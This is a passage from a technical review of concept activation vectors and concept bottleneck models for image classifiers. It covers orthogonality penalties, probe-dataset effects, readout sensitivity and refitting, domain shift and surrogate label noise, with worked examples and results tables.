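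In the experiments that favour patterns, Pahde and colleagues mostly used concepts they had planted themselves. In their FunnyBirds images, they chose all the other parts of each bird at random, so no part regularly accompanied the concept. They also fine-tuned networks that had learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma, penalising sensitivity along either the pattern or the SVM vector for the timestamp. In a VGG16, the share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern and to 0.55 with the SVM vector. In a ResNet18 and an EfficientNet, neither vector reduced the share by more than 0.03.

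### Beards, neckties and orthogonality

The direction learned for one concept can also pick up other concepts. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed pattern vectors for the 40 labelled attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "beard" and "necktie", got similar vectors, while attributes that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", got roughly opposite ones. When they added the necktie vector to a man's face in an image-generating model, he gained a mustache and glasses as well as a tie.

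Their remedy is to fit all vectors together and penalise the angles between them. With every vector scaled to length one, the objective is

*L* = *L*_CAV + α‖*CCᵀ* − *I*‖²

*L*_CAV is the usual objective for the individual vectors. The entries of *CCᵀ* are the cosines between all pairs of vectors, and *I* is the identity matrix. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, so it is zero only if all the vectors are perpendicular to each other. A pair with a cosine of 0.6 adds 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 to the penalty. A targeted version weights chosen pairs more or less than the rest.

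On CelebA, 300 rounds of training made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular and slightly lowered the average AUROC. AUROC rose most for "Pale Skin" and fell most for "Young". In a separate test with vectors trained from scratch, setting the penalty weight α between 0.0001 and 1 slightly raised the average AUROC, because the vectors were fitted jointly. With much larger values, AUROC fell sharply because the penalty outweighed the labels.

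AUROC on CelebA is a weak check, because the test photographs contain the same correlations as the training photographs. In another, more convincing experiment, Erogullari and colleagues pasted a timestamp into 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to 50% of the photographs with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A network trained on these pictures used the timestamp as a sign of blond hair. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the network's activations helped only slightly on photographs with timestamps and clearly reduced accuracy on clean ones. When they removed the orthogonalised vector instead, the network did well on both.

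Correlation between two concepts is not in itself a reason to avoid perpendicular vectors. The covariance between their scores is proportional to *c*₁ᵀΣ*c*₂, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This can be large even if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are perpendicular, so perpendicular vectors for "beard" and "necktie" can still produce scores that rise and fall together. Perpendicular vectors would even benefit a PCBM, because its scores would equal the coordinates and no longer count the overlap between vectors twice.

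A better objection is that some concepts overlap in meaning. "Smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" also got similar vectors in CelebA. A smile lifts the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so a smile vector perpendicular to the other two leaves out part of what a smile looks like. The penalty is reasonable for a timestamp and a white box, which have nothing in common visually. A builder has to judge each pair separately, and the targeted version at least allows this.

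A zero penalty does not show that the vectors are right, either. Rotating two perpendicular vectors together keeps them perpendicular, so the penalty is the same for the true pair and any rotated one. The choice between them depends on *L*_CAV, the term that mixed the concepts in the first place. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add that a high-dimensional space has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular vectors. The penalty therefore constrains the vectors very little unless the builder trains many of them together.

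### One concept, two datasets

The images used to learn a concept, often called the probe dataset, can change its vector almost completely. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) learned vectors for the same 32 concepts from ADE20k and from Pascal, two parts of Broden, using the same ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes. The AUROC values in the table, in percent, measure how well each vector detects its concept in the dataset it was learned from.

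| Concept | Cosine between the two vectors | AUROC, Pascal | AUROC, ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 88.1 | 92.0 |
| Rock | −0.024 | 82.8 | 92.6 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 75.4 | 79.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 79.3 | 89.0 |
| Box | 0.086 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 93.0 | 96.6 |

Both "rock" vectors detect rocks well, yet they are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the average cosine of 0.087 is not much higher than chance.

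Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is that the datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. In the difference of means, the average of the images without the concept counts as much as the average of those with it. If many of the images without bags show dogs, the vector for "bag" points partly away from dogs. Schnoor and colleagues consider the choice of counterexamples rather arbitrary and warn that it can strongly affect the vector.

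However, a low cosine may exaggerate the disagreement. If two vectors differ mainly in directions along which the embeddings hardly vary, they give most images nearly the same scores. A more direct check would be to use the ADE20k vectors to find the same concepts in Pascal, and vice versa.

Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. Anyone building a post-hoc CBM has another reason to want this match, because the scores have to be right on the task's images.

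### Tests to use in place of probe accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measurement. For "hard accuracy", they replace the background of each test image with a random picture that does not contain the concept. A probe that recognises horses by the meadows behind them should then fail. For the segmentation score, they calculate how much each position in the image contributes to the probe's output, and report the share of positive contributions that lies within the object's outline.

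They compared ordinary probes and patterns with segmentation probes, which they trained to respond only at positions inside the outline. They also trained a version of each that gives a feature the same weight wherever it appears. These pooled versions are the closest to a PCBM on a ResNet, whose final embedding is already an average over positions.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
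|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Pattern | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Segmentation | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Pattern, pooled | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

With new backgrounds, the accuracy of the best ordinary probe, a classifier, drops from 85% to 57%, close to guessing. Some of this drop probably comes from the pasted images themselves, which look unlike anything the network has seen, since even the probes trained on outlines reach only 61%. Still, the classifier loses 28 percentage points and the pooled segmentation probe only 12, so the classifier depends more on the surroundings. The segmentation scores support this, as less than a fifth of the classifier's positive evidence lies on the object. That fraction has to be compared with the object's size, because evidence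 spread evenly over the picture would score 0.15 for an object that fills 15% of it.

The remaining measurement is robustness to changes that leave the concept intact, such as mirroring the image, removing its colour or replacing the background. If such a change moves the embedding by Δ*z*, and *v* is the concept vector at length one, the score is the average of

1 − |*v* · Δ*z*| / ‖Δ*z*‖

All the probes scored above 0.9 for robustness, but a random direction in a space of 100,000 dimensions would score above 0.99. Robustness is therefore worth reporting only for a vector that also detects the concept.

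Heat maps showed that probes for "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image, a pattern not visible in the averages. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect the probes were detecting sky there. Pooling made these responses much less common.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest checking whether a concept is easier to learn than the classes it is supposed to explain. They trained linear probes on a ResNet18 and measured average precision, adjusted so that concepts and classes were equally rare. On the bird dataset, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. If a concept such as beak shape is so much harder to learn than the species, the network is unlikely to be using it to identify the species. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient, since a probe can also learn a concept easily from the features around it.

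The most informative tests need images in which the concept appears without the features that usually accompany it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that such images are scarce, that labels for them are rarely available, and that validation sets often repeat the correlations of the training set. Pasting in new backgrounds can produce such images for objects with a clear outline, but it does not help with a blue-whitish veil, which usually appears with other features of the same lesion.

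## Why does a linear rule over concepts depend on the exact directions?

The builder of a concept bottleneck model fits the weights of a linear readout to a particular set of concept vectors. If the vectors change but the weights don't, the decisions change too, sometimes a great deal. Refitting the weights may preserve the decisions, but it changes what the weights mean.

### How an error in a concept vector reaches the decision

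To keep the formulas short, let the rows of *C* be the concept vectors already divided by their squared lengths, so that the scores are *s* = *Cz*. For vectors of length one, this changes nothing. The logit of a class with the weights *w* is then

*w* · (*Cz*) + *b* = (*Cᵀw*) · *z* + *b*

The readout is a linear classifier on the embedding. Its weight vector, which we can call the class direction, is *u* = *Cᵀw*, the sum of the concept vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The builder fits *w*, but the decision depends on *u*, so it also depends on the concept vectors in *C*.

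Suppose the concept vectors contain errors *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, which form the rows of a matrix *E*, while *w* stays the same. The logit changes by

*wᵀEz* = *w*₁(*e*₁ · *z*) + … + *w*ₖ(*e*ₖ · *z*)

An error in a concept vector therefore matters more if the concept has a large weight and if the embedding extends far in the direction of the error.

For example, the concept vector *c* = (1, 0) gives the embedding *z* = (1, 5) a score of 1. Turning *c* by 10 degrees towards the second axis gives (0.985, 0.174), and the score becomes 0.985 + 0.868 = 1.85. The first entry contributes almost as much as before, so the increase comes from the second entry, which has nothing to do with the concept but is five times as large. Turning *c* by 10 degrees the other way would reduce the score to 0.12.

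Real embeddings also lie mostly outside any one concept's direction. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, so a concept score may be only about 4% of *z*'s length. Turning the concept direction by 10 degrees then changes the score by roughly four times its own size in the worst case, but by only about 17% if the turn is in a random direction.

Errors in concept vectors are seldom random, however. A horse vector learned from photographs of meadows leans towards grass, and the amount of grass varies a lot between photographs. The average squared change in the logit is

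*wᵀEMEᵀw*

where *M* is the average of *zzᵀ* over the task's images. The matrix *M* is large in directions where the embeddings are large and close to zero in directions that they hardly use. Two errors of the same angle can therefore have very different effects.

### Comparing the change with the margin

A changed logit alters the decision only if the change exceeds the margin, the gap between the logits of the winning class and its closest rival. Let *v* be the difference between the two classes' weights. The gap then changes by *vᵀEz*, and its size is at most

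‖*z*‖ (|*v*₁|‖*e*₁‖ + … + |*v*ₖ|‖*e*ₖ‖)

If this number is below the margin for every rival class, the decision is safe.

The lesion from the worked example has the embedding (3, 1, 2) and a margin of 1.0 in favour of malignant. The difference in weights is 1.2 for the veil and 1.0 for the streaks. If only the direction of the veil vector is wrong, the bound guarantees that the diagnosis stays the same for turns of up to 25 degrees. This is somewhat cautious, because the smallest turn that changes the diagnosis to benign is about 32 degrees. In that case, the veil vector turns directly away from the part of the embedding that is perpendicular to it.

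An error of that size is realistic, since the difference of means and the SVM vector for the same concept were about 26 to 36 degrees apart in the *FastCAV* tests. Replacing one with the other while keeping the old readout could change this diagnosis, but only if the vector rotated in nearly the worst direction.

### Concept vectors that nearly coincide

The weights of a readout can be much larger than the class direction they produce. This happens when two concept vectors are almost parallel and the class depends on the difference between them.

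Suppose the vectors for typical and atypical pigment networks both have length one and are 10 degrees apart. Both respond mainly to the presence of a network, which does not separate benign lesions from malignant ones. The useful direction is at right angles to the first vector, in the plane that the two vectors share. With *c*₁ = (1, 0, 0) and *c*₂ = (0.985, 0.174, 0), this direction is

(0, 1, 0) = 5.76*c*₂ − 5.67*c*₁

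The two large terms cancel almost completely, leaving a vector of length one. If *c*₂ tilts by 1 degree out of the plane, towards the third axis, its third entry becomes 0.0175, which the readout multiplies by 5.76. The class direction then becomes roughly (0, 1, 0.10), a tilt of 5.7 degrees.

The errors in the two vectors can also offset or reinforce each other. If both vectors tilt by 1 degree towards the third axis, the class direction hardly moves, because the weights have opposite signs. If they tilt in opposite directions, it moves by about 11 degrees. The class direction here depends on the difference between the vectors, so a bias that affects both equally does little harm.

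The table shows the same calculation for other angles between the two concept vectors. The last column gives the condition number of *C*, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value.

| Angle between concept vectors | Weights needed | Tilt of the class direction after a 1-degree error | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.0° | 1.0 |
| 60° | 1.15 and −0.58 | 1.2° | 1.7 |
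| 30° | 2.00 and −1.73 | 2.0° | 3.7 |
| 10° | 5.76 and −5.67 | 5.7° | 11.4 |
| 5° | 11.47 and −11.43 | 11.3° | 22.9 |
| 2° | 28.65 and −28.64 | 26.6° | 57.3 |

The singular values measure how much *Cᵀ* stretches a list of weights when it turns them into a class direction. The smallest one, σ_min, belongs to the combination of concept vectors that cancels most. If the vectors are linearly independent, a class direction *u* that is a weighted sum of them may need weights as large as ‖*u*‖/σ_min. Since the error in the class direction is *Eᵀw*, its size satisfies

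‖*Eᵀw*‖ / ‖*u*‖ ≤ κ · ‖*E*‖ / ‖*C*‖

Here κ is the condition number, and ‖*E*‖ and ‖*C*‖ are the largest singular values of the two matrices. A concept bank with κ = 11 can therefore turn a 1% error in the concept vectors into an 11% error in the class direction. A builder can compute κ from the vectors without any images or labels.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced nearly parallel concept vectors in a controlled experiment. They created Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images of geometric objects. In the simple version of the dataset, each object is a square, circle, triangle or plus, coloured red, green or blue, with a spotted, striped or solid texture. They trained the same small network on three variants of Elements and measured the cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle".

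When all combinations were equally common, the vectors for red and triangle showed no positive association. When all red objects were triangles but triangles could also be other colours, the cosine between the vectors was slightly positive. When all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red, the cosine was close to that between repeated runs for the same concept. A readout could then separate red from triangle only by giving the two vectors large, opposite weights. The training images in this last case contain no blue triangles, so they don't require such weights, and the problem would appear only when a blue triangle turned up later.

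Overlap between concept vectors can mislead even when the weights are moderate. In the second variant, Nicolson and colleagues tested which concepts influenced the class "striped triangles" by checking whether the class logit rose as the activations moved along each concept vector. The test indicated that the network used stripes, triangles and red. However, the definition of this class does not involve colour, and the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images with a striped triangle. They conclude that the network probably did not use red, and that the red vector scored high because it overlaps with the triangle vector.

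Nicolson and colleagues also trained vectors for the skin concepts in Derm7pt. When the counterexamples were lesions that lacked the structure in question, concepts with opposite meanings often had the most similar vectors. For example, the vector for regular vascular structures had a cosine of 0.11 with the one for irregular vascular structures and zero or negative cosines with all others. The researchers suspect that the shared counterexamples caused this, since the pattern disappeared with random ones. A cosine of 0.11 is an angle of 84 degrees, so separating this pair would not require large weights. But the similarity suggests that the vectors poorly capture the difference between regular and irregular structures, which matters to dermatologists.

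### Why refitting hides the error

So far the weights have stayed fixed. In practice, a builder fits the readout after choosing the concept vectors, so the weights can adapt to whatever the vectors measure.

Let *A* be any invertible matrix with *K* rows and *K* columns, and replace the concept bank *C* with *AC*. Each new concept vector is then a mixture of the old ones, and the new scores are *s*′ = *ACz* = *As*. If *W* was the old readout, the readout *WA*⁻¹ gives

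(*WA*⁻¹)(*As*) + *b* = *Ws* + *b*

These logits equal the old ones for every image. The conversion also works in reverse, so the two banks allow exactly the same set of classifiers. Without a penalty, the best fit makes the same predictions with either bank. Exchanging scores for coordinates was one example of this.

In the simplest case, a builder swaps the names of two concepts by mistake. If the streak vector is labelled "veil" and the veil vector is labelled "streaks", the refitted weights swap places too, so the accuracy stays the same but every explanation names the wrong concept.

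Mixing two concepts is a more likely mistake. For the lesion in the worked example, the veil score of 1.5 and the streak score of 2 contributed 1.2 × 1.5 + 1.0 × 2 = 3.8 towards malignant. Suppose most of the photographs used to learn the veil also showed irregular streaks, so that the new "veil" score is the sum of the old two, 3.5. The refitted readout is

1.2 × 3.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 3.8

The prediction is the same for this lesion and for all others. But the weight for irregular streaks has changed from 1.0 to −0.2, so the model now appears to treat a known warning sign as weak evidence that a lesion is harmless. The streak vector has not changed, but its weight has, because the veil vector now includes part of what the streak weight used to represent.

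When the readout is refitted without a penalty, its accuracy depends only on the span of the concept vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. But the meaning of each weight in the readout depends on the individual vectors, including those of the other concepts.

Refitting the weights fully repairs an error in the concept vectors only if the error leaves their span unchanged. In the example with the two pigment networks, the 1-degree error tilts the plane that contains the concept vectors, so no weights on the tilted vectors can bring the class direction closer than 5.7 degrees to the intended one. Accuracy may not drop, though, because a slightly different direction often separates the classes just as well.

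Individual directions matter less for accuracy as the concept bank grows. Once the bank has as many linearly independent vectors as the embedding has dimensions, it spans the whole space, and the refitted readout can reproduce any linear probe, whatever the vectors represent. The 112 bird concepts span at most 112 of 512 dimensions, so their directions can still affect accuracy. The 4,505 concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues used for ImageNet could span the whole space of a standard ResNet50 embedding, which has 2,048 dimensions.

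Tapli and colleagues propose to solve the problem with a nonlinear concept layer, which replaces the single linear map from embedding to concept scores with two linear layers separated by a ReLU. The whole model is then no longer equivalent to a linear probe on the embedding, and they argue that this makes predictions depend on the concepts. However, the readout is still linear in the concept scores, so it can compensate for any invertible mixture of them. A nonlinear concept layer can make accuracy depend on which concepts are on the list, but accuracy can't be used to check whether each score matches its concept name.

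### What a sparsity penalty changes

The equivalence is exact only if training doesn't penalise large weights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues penalise mainly the sum of the weights' absolute values, which usually differs between *W* and *WA*⁻¹.

Suppose a class depends on the veil alone, with weights of 1 for the veil and 0 for the streaks. If we rotate the two score axes by 45 degrees, the same rule needs two weights of about 0.71. The sum of the weights' absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41, while the sum of their squares stays at 1. The absolute-value penalty therefore favours vectors that let the readout express a class with few concepts. If the true rule uses few concepts, correct vectors have an advantage, and a bank of mixed vectors may lose some accuracy at the same penalty strength.

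The squared term provides no such help, because any rotation or reflection of the scores leaves it unchanged. Neither term reveals swapped names, since swapping two weights changes neither sum. The absolute-value term also responds to differences unrelated to meaning. If a builder halves all of a concept's scores, the readout needs twice the weight to produce the same effect, which doubles the penalty on that weight.

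The penalty matters far more in some models than in others. Yuksekgonul and colleagues divide λ by the number of concepts times the number of classes. With the values they chose, the penalty per unit of weight is about 0.12 in the skin model (2/16) and about 0.0000004 in the bird model (0.01/22,400). The two models' scores differ in scale, so these figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the bird readout is close to an unpenalised one. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the individual vectors.

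Small weights have a further benefit. If all concept vectors have length one and each is off by at most an angle θ, the logit changes by at most

2 sin(θ/2) · ‖*z*‖ · ‖*w*‖₁

The penalty keeps ‖*w*‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, small, so it also limits the damage from wrong directions. For the two pigment-network vectors, the weights 5.76 and −5.67 give a sum of 11.4. A strong penalty would rule out such large weights, even if that made the readout's class direction less accurate. The rule would then lose some accuracy on the training images but be less sensitive to errors in the vectors.

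### A test with known concepts

The accuracy of a fixed rule matters even if builders can always refit theirs, because the people who read concept scores don't refit. A dermatologist who reads a high score for "blue-whitish veil" interprets it by what she knows about real veils. She applies the same rule from concepts to diagnoses even if the score measures something else.

Schmalwasser and colleagues compared fixed and refitted rules on the Elements dataset, where the true concepts are known. They trained a small convolutional network on images with several objects and froze it. The new task was to classify single-object images into 36 classes, one for each combination of colour, shape and texture, such as "red striped square".

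They built eight concept bottlenecks on this backbone. Four were PCBMs with correct concept labels but different concept images:

- *Task images* show a single object, as in the task itself.
- *All objects share the concept*: each image shows several objects, and for "striped" all of them are striped.
- *At least one object has the concept*: each image shows several objects, of which only one needs to be striped.
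- *Out-of-domain images* show the concept in a visually different form, such as an abstract striped pattern.

Schmalwasser and colleagues trained the other four bottlenecks on the task's own images, but with imperfect labels. Three used the Label-free CBM method. One of these had correct labels with 25% random noise added, and the other two had labels from CLIP and from DINOv3, another image model. The fourth bottleneck was a VLG-CBM with labels from the object detector Grounding DINO.

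For each model, Schmalwasser and colleagues first fitted a readout to the concept scores in the usual way, then replaced it with a fixed rule, the optimal rule for predicting the class from the true concepts. They compare this to the independent scheme of Koh and colleagues, in which the second part of the model learns from true concept labels. In Koh and colleagues' bird models, whose backbones were not frozen, the independent scheme was about as accurate as the sequential one, in which the second part learns from predicted concepts. One would expect this when the predicted concepts match their labels about 97% of the time.

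In the table, "cosine" compares each concept vector with a reference vector that Schmalwasser and colleagues learned from the full training set of the task with correct labels. "Fit to own labels" is the concept accuracy on the kind of images and labels that the model learned from. All concept measures are averages over the concepts.

| Model and source of the concepts | Cosine | Fit to own labels | Concept accuracy on the task | Refitted readout | Fixed rule |
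|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBM, task images | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PCBM, all objects share the concept | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PCBM, at least one object has the concept | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| PCBM, out-of-domain images | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Label-free CBM, 25% random label noise | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Label-free CBM, CLIP labels | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
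| Label-free CBM, DINOv3 labels | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| VLG-CBM, Grounding DINO labels | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With a refitted readout, all eight models are at least 99% accurate. With the fixed rule, which uses the concept scores without adjustment, accuracy ranges from 100% down to 4%, where guessing would give 2.8%. The difference is clearest for the out-of-domain PCBM. Its vectors detect the concepts almost perfectly in the images they came from, and its refitted readout has an error rate of zero to two decimal places, but the fixed rule names the right class only 21% of the time.

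The gap between the last two columns shows how much the refitted readout compensates for the concept scores, but wrong directions need not be the only cause. A fixed rule also fails if the directions are right but the scores have incompatible scales. Suppose the rule adds up the scores for each class's colour, shape and texture and picks the class with the highest total. If the "red" score ranges from 0 to 10 and the "blue" score from 0 to 1, the rule will pick red classes too often, even if each score separates its own concept perfectly. Rescaling and shifting each score separately before applying the fixed rule would test for this. Any remaining errors would have to come from the scores themselves.

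Concept accuracy does not reliably predict the fixed rule's accuracy either. Each image shows three of the ten concepts (one colour, one shape and one texture), so a model that always predicted "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 0.70 if every image-concept pair counts equally.

That is exactly the figure for the PCBM that learned from images in which all objects share the concept, although its fixed rule is 99% accurate. A likely explanation is that its cut-off for "present" suits images full of red objects, so a single red object falls below it. The "red" score may still be higher than the "blue" and "green" scores, which is enough for a rule that picks the class with the highest total. The VLG-CBM has the opposite problem. Its concept accuracy is 0.85, but a model can reach a high average by correctly marking absent concepts as absent. A class is right only if colour, shape and texture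 are all right.

The test is also unusually clean, because the objects are simple and the class follows from the concepts by definition. For photographs, there may be no known fixed rule that works well. On the bird images, a fixed rule would do badly even with perfect concept scores, since Saralajew and colleagues reached 37.5% with the true annotations. The Elements results show that a refitted readout can hide severe errors, but not how often this happens with natural images.

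Correct concept vectors do not guarantee that a refitted readout uses only the concepts, either, so a builder has to check fidelity and leakage separately. Schmalwasser and colleagues applied a measure of information leakage that is zero by definition for the fixed rule. With the refitted readout, leakage was 0.56 for the vectors learned from the task's own images, which gave the best concepts among the PCBMs, and 0.41 for the out-of-domain vectors, which gave the worst.

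### Why the angle alone does not settle fidelity

The row with random label noise seems to contradict the argument about exact directions. Its vectors are almost perpendicular to the reference (average cosine 0.02), yet they detect the concepts with 98% accuracy, and the fixed rule works almost as well with them as with the best vectors. The VLG-CBM vectors have the same average cosine, but the fixed rule is 4% accurate with them.

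Random label errors largely average out in training, which explains the high concept accuracy but not the low cosine. The two can occur together if the embeddings barely vary in some directions. For example, the reference vector (1, 0) and a learned vector (1, 50) have a cosine of 0.02. If the second entry of the embeddings typically varies by only 0.001, it changes the learned score by about 0.05, while the first entry may change it by 1 or more. The two vectors then give almost the same scores on every image. In the formula *wᵀEMEᵀw*, the error *E* is large only in a direction where *M* is almost zero, so the result is small.

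A vector can also be close to the reference vector and still give scores that correlate weakly with the reference scores. For example, a vector with a cosine of 0.97 is 14 degrees away from the reference, so it has a small error component perpendicular to it. If the embeddings vary ten times as much along the direction of this error as along the reference vector, the correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.37.

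A better comparison therefore takes the embeddings into account. If Σ is their covariance matrix on the task's images, the correlation between the scores of two concept vectors is

*c*₁ᵀΣ*c*₂ / √(*c*₁ᵀΣ*c*₁ · *c*₂ᵀΣ*c*₂)

This is a cosine that weights each direction by how much the embeddings vary along it. It equals the ordinary cosine if the embeddings vary equally in all directions. A constant difference between the scores doesn't change it, so it would not reveal a wrong cut-off for "present".

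How a vector was trained probably also affects the cosines in the table. All four models that used the methods of Label-free CBM or VLG-CBM have cosines of 0.05 or less, whether their concepts are good or bad, while all four PCBMs have cosines of at least 0.47. Many different vectors can score the images alike, and different training objectives can produce different ones, so it is safer to compare cosines only between models trained in the same way. Even then, cosines are only a rough guide to the fixed rule's accuracy. The PCBMs with cosines of 0.57 and 0.47 are on average about 55 and 62 degrees from the reference, but the rule is 85% accurate for one and 21% for the other.

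Rocchi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing sparse autoencoders with concept bottleneck models trained end to end. They measure both whether the directions are alike and whether the concepts respond to the same images, and show that a high value on the first measure does not imply a high value on the second. In a ResNet50, the autoencoder directions from early layers were geometrically closer to the bottleneck's concept vectors than those from late layers, but the late layers predicted the bottleneck's concept scores better.

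## How do borrowed datasets and machine-made labels distort the concepts?

With the fixed rule, two of the bottlenecks in the Elements test had very low accuracy: 21% for the PCBM with out-of-domain concept images and 4% for the VLG-CBM with labels from Grounding DINO. The PCBM learned from correctly labelled images of the wrong kind, while the VLG-CBM learned from the task's own images, many of which had wrong labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues analyse both problems mathematically and propose a way to measure each.

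### Concepts learned from another dataset

Suppose a builder learns a vector for "striped" from pictures of fabric and applies it to pictures of birds. The stripes on fabric are regular and fill the picture, while those on a bird may be a few thin streaks on the breast. People would call both striped, but the direction that separates striped fabric from plain fabric may not separate striped birds from plain ones. Statisticians call this difference between datasets covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images, *P*(*x*), changes but the probability that a given image shows the concept, *P*(*c*|*x*), stays the same.

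To estimate the damage, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 for classifiers trained on one kind of data and used on another:

*J*_task ≤ *J*_aux + ½*d̂* + Ω + λ

- *J*_task is the average absolute error of the concept predictions on the task's images, which the builder can't measure without concept labels.
- *J*_aux is the same error on the borrowed images, which do have labels.
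- *d̂* is the divergence, an estimate of how easily a classifier can tell the two sets of embeddings apart. It runs from 0 to 2.
- Ω allows for having only a limited number of images. It shrinks with more images and grows with the flexibility of the classifier and the confidence required.
- λ is the smallest total error that any single concept vector could achieve on the two datasets together.

The builder can't compute λ either, because it depends on the true concepts in the task's images. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat it as negligible because they assume that a concept's definition does not change between datasets. Under that assumption, one way of labelling all the images is correct, but a linear layer on a frozen backbone may be unable to reproduce it. If no single direction detects stripes on both fabric and birds, λ is large even if everyone agrees on what stripes are.

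The definition of a concept may also change. Dermatologists at two clinics might disagree about how faint a blue-whitish veil can be and still count. The divergence does not reflect such a disagreement, because it depends only on the images.

### Estimating the shift without concept labels

To estimate the divergence, Schmalwasser and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell from an embedding whether an image comes from the borrowed dataset or the task. If ε is its error rate on held-out images, then

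*d̂* ≈ 2(1 − 2ε)

A classifier that can only guess has an ε of 0.5, so the divergence is 0. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time gives a divergence of 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. A perfect classifier adds 1, the largest possible error for a yes-or-no concept, so the bound guarantees nothing. The estimate is therefore more useful for ranking several borrowed datasets than for predicting the error on any one of them.

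On the synthetic Elements images, the estimate ranked datasets well. Schmalwasser and colleagues paired four image sets, using each in turn as the source of the concept and as the target. The divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual generalisation error, the difference between a concept vector's error rates on the target and source images.

They also ran a smaller test on photographs, with the bird dataset and Broden as source and target, and found a correlation above 0.85. Two datasets give only four pairings, so this result adds little if the correlation was taken over the pairings' averages. They had to match concepts by hand, for example "upperparts" in the bird dataset with "body" in Broden. A bird's upperparts are only part of its body, so the concept's definition changed somewhat between the datasets.

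The way they trained the concept vectors may have strengthened the correlation. In their published procedure, the examples with the concept come from the source dataset and those without it come from the target. A classifier can separate the two groups by learning which dataset an image belongs to, and this is easiest when the datasets differ most. It would then mark the concept absent in nearly every target image. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned CIFAR concepts from Broden, both groups came from Broden, so this shortcut was not available. The divergence may therefore predict errors less well for a PCBM whose concepts are learned as theirs were.

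A high divergence can also be a false alarm, because the classifier may pick up differences unrelated to the concept, such as the camera or the background. For example, images of several objects are easy to tell from images of one, yet concept vectors learned from groups of objects that all shared the concept gave 99% accuracy with the fixed rule on single objects.

The task's images can also change once the model is in use, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that earlier methods keep the concept bank fixed after deployment, and proposes adapting it to the new images.

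### Why some label errors cancel out

Surrogate labels avoid covariate shift because another model labels the task's own images. But that model makes errors, and the damage depends more on which images it mislabels than on how many.

A short derivation shows why. Take one concept, let *t* be its true label (1 or 0) and *t̃* the surrogate label, and let *p* be the concept layer's prediction for an image with the embedding *z*. For a linear layer with the usual yes-or-no loss, the gradient with respect to the concept vector is the average of

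(*p* − label) *z*

Training on the surrogate labels stops where this gradient is zero, so the average of (*p* − *t̃*)*z* is 0. At the same point, the gradient of the true objective is the average of (*p* − *t*)*z*. Adding and subtracting *t̃* splits it in two:

average of (*p* − *t*)*z* = average of (*p* − *t̃*)*z* + average of (*t̃* − *t*)*z*

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves the average product of the label error and the embedding. If this average is also zero, the layer has learned the best possible concept vector despite the wrong labels, because any local minimum of this kind of loss is also a global minimum. Otherwise, a different vector would predict the true concept better.

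Schmalwasser and colleagues prove this for a family of losses that includes squared error and VLG-CBM's loss. The proof does not directly cover the cubed similarity that Label-free CBM uses.

Their example of a harmful error is a labeller that labels an image "boat" whenever it contains water. Suppose the embedding has two entries, the first equal to 1 if there is a boat and the second equal to 1 if there is water. Of all images, 20% show a boat on water, 20% show open water and 60% show neither. The labeller is wrong only on open water, where the error *t̃* − *t* is 1, so the average product of the error and the embedding is (0, 0.2). The positive second entry means that the learned vector gives water too much weight. The surrogate labels match the embedding's second entry perfectly, so the layer learns the direction (0, 1), which is a water detector at right angles to the boat direction.

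Suppose the labeller recognises boats, but a random 25% of its labels are flipped. An image with a boat then gets the label 1 three times out of four, and any other image one time out of four. A layer trained with squared error and a constant term learns the vector (0.5, 0) and scores images with boats 0.75 and all others 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies every image correctly. The labeller with random errors makes more mistakes than the one that confuses boats with water, but the layer still learns the concept of a boat.

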